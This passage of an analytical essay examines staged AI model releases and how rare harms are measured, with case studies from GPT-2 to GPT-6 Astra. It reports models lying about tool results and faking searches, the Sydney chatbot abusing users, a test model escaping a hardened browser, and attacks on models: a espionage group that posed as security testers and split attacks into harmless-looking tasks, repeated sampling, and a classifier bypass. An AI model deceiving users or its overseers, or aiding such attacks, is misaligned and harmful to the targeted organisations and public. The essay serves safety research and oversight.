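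A company with a billion users can easily find 5 million for a test. So the second assumption, that harm is frequent enough for a test to detect, holds for a fairly wide range of harms at the largest companies. It fails when the harm is very rare, or when it is less rare but the change in its rate is small.

### Small percentages of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The technology ethicist Irina Raicu noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The Decoder, a technology news site, multiplied these figures to get about 560,000 people a week in the first group and 1.2 million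 in the second.

The figures count people who showed signs of distress and do not indicate that ChatGPT caused it. But even a small change in the rate would affect many people. If an update raised the rate of psychosis or mania signs by a tenth, from 0.07 to 0.077 percent, 56,000 more people a week would show them. A test would need about 2.35 million users per arm to detect that increase, which is feasible. If the update raised the rate by a hundredth, 5,600 more people a week would show signs, but a test would need about 225 million users per arm. The two arms together would include more than half of everyone who used ChatGPT.

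Those sums also assume that OpenAI can recognise the signs, which is hard when they are so rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01 percent of messages, or 100 in a million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that caught 99 percent of these messages and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would correctly flag 99 messages in a million and wrongly flag about 10,000. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

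For this reason OpenAI also tests models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong, in addition to taking live measurements. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, according to OpenAI's automated graders, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Failures are common in a test like this, so a few conversations are enough to show a clear improvement, but OpenAI acknowledges that the results don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

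### Attackers are not a random sample

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a short textbook extract, points out that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. Side effects fit that description reasonably well, as does even distress among users, but attacks fit it badly.

One reason is that there are few capable attackers and they choose when to act. Suppose that 20 groups have both the skill and the motive to use a new model for espionage. A random 1 percent of users has an 82 percent chance of including none of them. The groups left out can wait for the wide release, and may then need a few weeks to find a way past the safeguards. A group that doesn't want to wait can open hundreds of accounts, so that at least one is likely to be in the 1 percent. When one group finds a method that works, others may copy it, causing a cluster of cases.

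Attackers also try again after a failure. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 attempts, a user who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Real models can produce harmful answers that a small test would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models without using any tricks to get past their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent-looking changes of wording also mattered, and in one case a paraphrase raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a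 million to 19 percent.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

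The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and each task looked legitimate by itself. A filter that judged requests one at a time would have had little evidence of an attack. The sustained pattern of activity exposed the group, but only after the campaign was under way.

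Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. It does not say when the first intrusion took place, so the length of the delay is unclear. It was long enough for Claude to extract data from at least one technology company, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. Closing the accounts would not have undone either. (Claude also hindered its operators somewhat by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.)

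An A/B test would have missed all this, but monitoring partly worked. Monitoring needs only one recognisable case, so the rarity of a harm is less of an obstacle than it is for a statistical comparison. This case, though, became recognisable only as the activity continued. Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

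### Replaying old conversations with a new model

If live tests reveal rare harms too late, developers could instead try to forecast them before release. OpenAI announced a method for this, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes five steps.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it.
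2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. For each known kind, a grader (GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed set of instructions) counts how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

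Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hateful or extremist material, and forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. For GPT-5.4, they registered their predictions before release. After release, they improved the simulation and revised the predictions before looking at the real rates.

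The main result compares how often the simulation and OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and it covers nine of the categories. Over three releases, this gave 27 cases in which both methods made a prediction. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent). The gap was smaller over all 27 cases, with the simulation right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

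The simulation did worse against a simpler baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay what it had been under the previous model. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this baseline, and it did not. For GPT-5.4 the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score over all 20, which measured how surprising the real counts would be if the forecasts were right, was no better (p = 0.66). The simulation did better where the real rate had changed more, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

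It is fair to care most about the large changes. But a company learns which rates have changed a lot only after the release, so before the release it cannot tell whether to trust the simulation or the old figure. (The simulation also estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes.)

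A few of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show the range. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive because a company would want to know before a launch that dishonesty about tools will triple. The worst prediction is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

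Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations matched real use, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors did. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed that difference, which is encouraging, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

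Models also rarely recognise the simulation as a test, an advantage over older tests. When asked to sort conversations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real ones and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as evaluations, against nearly 100 percent for traditional evaluations. Outsiders can use a version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, though the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data.

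### How rare is too rare for the simulation

OpenAI has given two figures for the rarest behaviour its method can detect. Williams and colleagues use a threshold of about 0.003 percent, or one reply in 35,000. In its announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

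The stricter standard explains most of the gap. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5 percent for each. For a 99.5 percent chance of seeing at least ten cases, the expected number must be about 20, which is 0.00286 percent of the 700,000 conversations in the sample. These were real GPT-5.4 conversations, so this threshold describes the audit after release. The samples from the three earlier models had only about 200,000 conversations each, so by the same standard they would be reliable only down to a rate of one in 10,000.

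OpenAI does not explain the figure of one in 200,000, but a behaviour that rare would turn up about once in a sample of 200,000. The figure is best read as the lowest rate the method can detect. Even in the sample of 700,000, such a behaviour would have only a 0.3 percent chance of appearing ten or more times.

On a service that handles a billion messages a day, something that happens once in 200,000 messages happens 5,000 times a day. Catastrophic failures may be much rarer than that. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it, the same as in the 1 percent stage of a release to a billion users. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), not a replacement.

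The method is weakest at forecasting what attackers will do, because it replays requests made to an older model, and people rarely ask a model for help it is too weak to give. The main forecasts also left out conversations from the API and from Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, the tool used in the espionage case. Williams and colleagues simulated coding agents separately, using 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees and a second model to imitate tool responses. An AI judge could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones, picking the simulated one as real 49.5 percent of the time. But the original sessions came from employees, who are unlikely to use a coding agent as a hostile state would.

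### Extrapolating from near misses

A simulation counts failures, so it misses any that never appear in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describe a method that also uses near misses. A prompt that a model refuses once might still elicit a harmful response one time in a thousand or one time in a billion. They call this rate the prompt's elicitation probability, and they measure it for every prompt in a test.

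The riskiest prompts in a sample get riskier as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase often follows a regular pattern. In an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time the prompts become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. A company that saw no failure in its test should then expect 100,000 prompts to include one that makes the model fail one time in ten.

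In practice they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for high scores

log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

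To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small samples to predict the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in much larger ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time overall, and 86 percent of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous error, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts also did well on multiple-choice questions that tested whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

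These are good results for so little data, but the conditions were favourable. The test and deployment prompts came from the same pool, nobody adapted their prompts to the model's answers, and the largest deployment was at most a thousand times the size of the test. For most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful answer because this is quick to compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words.

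Angell and colleagues have largely solved that last problem. They estimate the probability of *any* harmful answer by sampling from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, and correcting for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely from the altered copy than from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a case. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates also predicted the worst case among held-out prompts. That was an easy test, though, because there were only about twice as many held-out prompts as other prompts, and both sets were paraphrases of the same 309 requests.

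Other work points to limits that better sampling does not remove. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) considers a tester who tries each problem a fixed number of times and wants to know how often a larger number of attempts would succeed. Even with unlimited problems, the results fit a range of answers, so the tester has to make an assumption to forecast a single one. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses. But their prompts were artificial strings generated from random numbers, and they caution that the results do not estimate frequencies in real use.

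Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran the most direct check of Jones and colleagues' method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

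Their explanation is that the straight line describes only the kinds of prompt in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts are a poor guide to its scores on this rare kind, no forecast based on the common ones can be reliable. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts for each substance with one model and one set of instructions, so the prompts were probably much more alike than real ones. Any test before the release would also miss tricks that attackers invent afterwards.

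Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast line, instead of changing the forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The training needs safeguards, such as a rule that blocks changes that would raise a prompt's risk. When they removed this rule, the forecast still improved, but the model's highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they leave tests on frontier models to future work.

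## Choosing who gets a model first

LinkedIn chose the first users of new releases at random. This makes sense for a feed, because one user's reaction is about as informative as another's. The choice matters more for a hazardous model, because a handful of capable attackers can do most of the damage. AI developers have therefore tried several other ways to choose the first users.

### Five ways to set a stage

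Each stage of a staged rollout consists of the people who have access and the safeguards that apply to them. A developer can set a stage in at least five ways.

| Stage set by | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random share of users | Ordinary faults, at the rate the whole public would meet them | Very rare harms, and harm to people outside the test |
| Country | Faults that appear only in real use | How people elsewhere will use the model |
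| Model size | Whether a risk grows from one size to the next | Misuse that only the largest version makes worthwhile |
| Vetted identity | What the model can do in skilled, well-meaning hands | How ordinary users and attackers will behave |
| Strength of safeguards | How well the safeguards hold up against the public | What attackers would do without them |

Releasing a model to a random 1 percent of users first is a good defence against ordinary faults. If a new version sometimes gives bad advice about medicines, the limited release does about a hundredth of the damage a full release would, and ten million users are enough to reveal the problem. It does little to keep out attackers, who can open hundreds of accounts so that at least one is likely to be selected.

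Vetting, which means checking who people are and what they want the model for, excludes most attackers. But the people who pass are not representative of users in general. If 50 security teams use a model without incident, the developer can be fairly confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of incidents among security teams is below 6 percent. The developer still doesn't know the rate among other users, such as lonely teenagers or thieves.

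The time between release stages matters as much as who gets access at each one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes it as time to monitor malicious users and research possible harms. There is no standard interval, and the paper estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Five releases between 2019 and 2026 show how developers used that time.

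### GPT-2, released by size

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. The first, in February, had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited only how capable the public model was. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

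During the gaps of roughly three months between releases, OpenAI watched public online forums for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers who studied the model as it grew (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

When OpenAI published the last version of GPT-2, it reported that its monitoring had found "no strong evidence of misuse". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen no code, documentation or actual cases. This is weak evidence of safety, because a capable group has no reason to discuss its plans on a public forum, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. The smaller versions may also have written too poorly to be worth misusing, in which case the lack of observed misuse would not show that the largest version was safe.

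The partners' work was more informative. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions of GPT-2, and the scores out of 10 rose with model size, from 6.07 to 6.72 to 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found a route to misuse that nine months of watching forums had not revealed: further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, among them white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

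The findings seem to have affected the schedule only modestly. A sharp jump in credibility might have delayed the last version, but by then a delay would have achieved little. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* reported in August 2019 that OpenAI had spoken to five organisations that had replicated the model, and others had since released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its original plan, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

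### The Bing chatbot in India

In February 2023 Microsoft launched the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Within days the chatbot was insulting some users. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

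Microsoft apparently had a chance to discover problems with its chatbot Sydney outside the lab. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. According to the post, when Gupta threatened to report the chatbot for rudeness, it replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed".

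Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were real, but there is good reason to believe them. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) found that complaints on the forum dated back to November. Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) pointed out that the thread was posted a week before ChatGPT's release, so the user could hardly have been imitating the stories that came out in February. Microsoft later took the forum down, but an archived copy survives.

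That left Microsoft more than two months between the complaint and the launch. The company said it had used insights from the early tests in developing the new Bing, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive replies. If so, the tuning did not work well enough. The complaint may also never have reached anyone who could act on it. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to the thread, wrote that the Microsoft representative who answered it had "no idea what's going on".

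The trial was also weak evidence because the model changed before launch. The Indian tests used earlier models, while the version launched in February ran partly on GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model that Microsoft (2023) said it had worked with for months. Even if the trial had found no problems, it would not have shown that the new Bing was safe. Still, the abuse in the trial was a reason to check whether the new version was also abusive.

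Microsoft found a remedy only after the launch, when people in more than 169 countries were already testing the chatbot. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported after the first week that chats of 15 or more questions could provoke replies in the wrong tone. The company then capped chats at five per session and 50 per day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. Microsoft could have applied this crude fix on the first day if someone had read Gupta's post and tried a long, hostile conversation with the new model.

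### Mythos Preview and the time it takes to patch

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for a different reason. The model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic wanted defenders to use it before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

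The flaws were real, and some were very old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Partners that owned the code could fix it quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

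Open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers, was patched much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to them, or about 6 percent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design the fixes.

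If all 75 patches arrived in the 45 days between the launch and the update, maintainers were fixing roughly 1.7 serious flaws a day. At that rate, they would need about nine months to fix the 455 flaws they already knew about, and more than two years to fix those and the 827 still to come. The work would probably take less time than this, because Anthropic had reported many of the flaws only recently, missed some patches that maintainers made without an announcement, and expected the pace to pick up.

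Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that people have time to install the update. The whole process takes about 59 days from report to publication. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Glasswing. Details of a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, and patched in the average time, could therefore have been published shortly before the release, but a flaw reported in May would still have been going through the process.

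Within weeks, therefore, a company can fix many flaws in its own code and volunteers can fix the most urgent ones, but neither can work through everything such a model finds. Within days, they can do almost nothing beyond releasing an emergency patch.

The real deadline, however, is arguably the arrival of a similar model from another company without safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had put such safeguards in its public model, and it feared a rival model without them most. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. On that timetable, defenders had a reasonable chance of fixing the flaws already reported if they started at once.

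The first eight weeks changed the next stage. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries the first group had mostly left out, such as power, water and healthcare. It also decided to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. The partners had no reason to attack, so they could not tell Anthropic whether its safeguards would stop an attacker.

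### One model with two levels of safeguard

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It made Fable 5 available to everyone, and Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It had set the classifiers broadly enough to catch many harmless requests, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A planned programme for biologists would remove the biology safeguards but keep the cyber ones, the reverse of Mythos 5.

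With this design, the danger depends on how many attackers get through the vetting and how many get past the classifiers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to use the model for break-ins. Vetting wrongly admits two of them to Mythos 5, and each of the other 998 has a 1 percent chance of getting past Fable 5's classifiers. About ten then succeed with the public version, against two with the restricted one. In this example, the public version lets more attackers through as long as the chance of getting past its classifiers is above about one in 500. The attackers' chances are also not independent, since one published trick may work for all of them.

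Much therefore depended on the classifiers. On 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it called its own safeguards "robust enough". The change was probably less serious than it looks. Anthropic had worked on the classifiers for months and had doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the month before the launch, so the last test results may have arrived that week. But outsiders could not tell from the two statements what had changed.

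In April, Anthropic said it would launch the safeguards first on a model in its less capable Opus series, where a failure would matter less. This was a sensible way to test them, and it followed the same order as GPT-2's staged release, which began with the least capable version. The drawback is that attackers have less reason to break into a weaker model, so the safeguards may not face serious attacks until the stronger model is released.

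Before the launch, Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If every hour of effort had the same independent chance of success, 1,000 hours without a success would rule out only rates above about one in 333 hours. A hundred attackers could put in 333 hours in an evening. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

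Within three days of the public release, researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend both models until the end of the month. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, because weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others could check it by running the same requests on older public models.

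In response to this discovery, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and Fable 5 returned with it on 1 July. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, so for a time access depended partly on nationality.

Fable 5 also had a staggered rollout for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic expected more demand than its computers could handle, so it included the model in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra after that. A developer may therefore widen access in steps only because it lacks servers.

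### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI had its own trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that others do not get. In April 2026, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security, to thousands of developers. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* (2026) describes the more selective preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber that followed. This model refused fewer requests, and OpenAI offered it only to defenders of critical infrastructure, for work such as authorised attempts to break into their own systems. Most developers were to use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with somewhat looser safeguards, through the Trusted Access for Cyber scheme.

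By August the security programme was called Daybreak and had two tiers, Blue and Red. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that the higher tier gave partners a more capable cybersecurity model. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* identified the new model as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

GPT-6 Astra strained these arrangements further. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that, with suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without a person directing each step. In tests by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

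OpenAI released the model on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that paying users and developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue later. 9to5Mac noted that OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group first.

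Notebookcheck reported that Astra reached subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, one of the cheaper paid plans, after one day, but only in OpenAI's tools for coding and longer tasks. OpenAI compensated paying users by resetting their usage limits once for each day they waited.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) said the rollout started with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. A one-day head start is too short for that, since serious flaws in open-source code took two weeks to patch on average. It is also too short to learn much about the model. OpenAI does not seem to have published anything it learned from the first organisations before the wider release, and it had announced the next stage before they started. A disaster on the first day could presumably have stopped the rollout, but a first stage should do more than allow for that.

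The public's protection came mostly from work OpenAI had done earlier. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and paused some of its training, to strengthen the safeguards. When tested with attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and human investigations. For accounts that seem risky, it makes the model refuse a wider range of requests, so two people on the same plan may get different safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools, and that this takes a lot of computing power.

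The slower part of the release, in which the strongest cyber functions go to testers and then to Daybreak Blue, gives OpenAI more opportunity to learn. OpenAI set no public date for that step, so it could wait for results before going ahead.

### Who passes the vetting

Vetting can fail. There were reports of unauthorised access to Mythos, and older releases had leaked more completely. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the first release. An intruder who can only use a model on the developer's servers is easier to deal with, because the developer can close the account, but the intruder can still use any flaws they have already found.

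Failures also become more likely as a programme grows. Suppose good vetting wrongly approves one applicant in 1,000. The chance that at least one approved organisation is bad is about 5 percent with 50 organisations, 18 percent with 200 and over 99 percent with 5,000. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At 200,000, the same vetting would admit about 200 bad applicants, not counting dishonest employees or stolen passwords at the good ones.

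The developers add safeguards beyond the initial check. Anthropic requires new Glasswing partners to meet its security standards before they get access, and it keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Since June 2026 OpenAI has required individual developers who use its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security, and it lets organisations attest that their logins resist phishing. These measures should help against stolen accounts but do less against a legitimate customer with bad intentions, where the developer depends on monitoring.

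Keeping the group small avoids most of these failures, but it favours large organisations. The named Glasswing partners included several of the richest companies in the world, and they got early use of a model that was good at much more than security. Anthropic replies that these companies write software that everyone else depends on. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a fair reason to put them first, but their early access does less for a small hospital with a badly configured network, which will not be safer until someone has time to fix it.

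The other reply is financial support. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, the price would be $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) and $125 per million of output. A volunteer maintainer could hardly afford that, although maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme. Mythos 5 costs less than half as much. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services.

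Subsidies help with the cost, but the developer still chooses who gets access, which can affect what testers report. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing early access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed giving the choice to a neutral "staged release board", which could also pick testers with a wider range of uses in mind. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. In October it opened a programme that security teams can apply to, with three tiers of access, and moved existing Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier.

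## Harm during internal testing

A company trains and tests a model, and lets its own staff use it, before giving outsiders access. In a staged rollout, this should be the safest stage. LinkedIn's formula scales risk with the share of traffic that gets a new version, which is zero before release. If a new version can harm only the people who use it, it can't hurt anyone outside the company before release.

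Internal testing of a feed ranking, or of a chatbot that can only write text, poses little risk to outsiders because bad output does nothing until somebody reads it. An agent can also run commands, send messages and open web pages. If the computer it runs on has any route to the internet, an agent in a test can upload a file or break into someone else's server. This harms the server's owner, who has never used the model and may never have heard of it.

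Models in internal tests are also often more dangerous than the public versions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, explains why the company now controls research more strictly. A Japanese account of it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists three reasons: the models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them in larger groups than the public can (OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics), and during training they take many actions that no person looks at. In tests of hacking ability, testers also weaken a model's refusals on purpose, because they can't measure how well it attacks if it refuses to try.

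### The long-running model

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI let staff use the model on a limited, monitored basis. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong.

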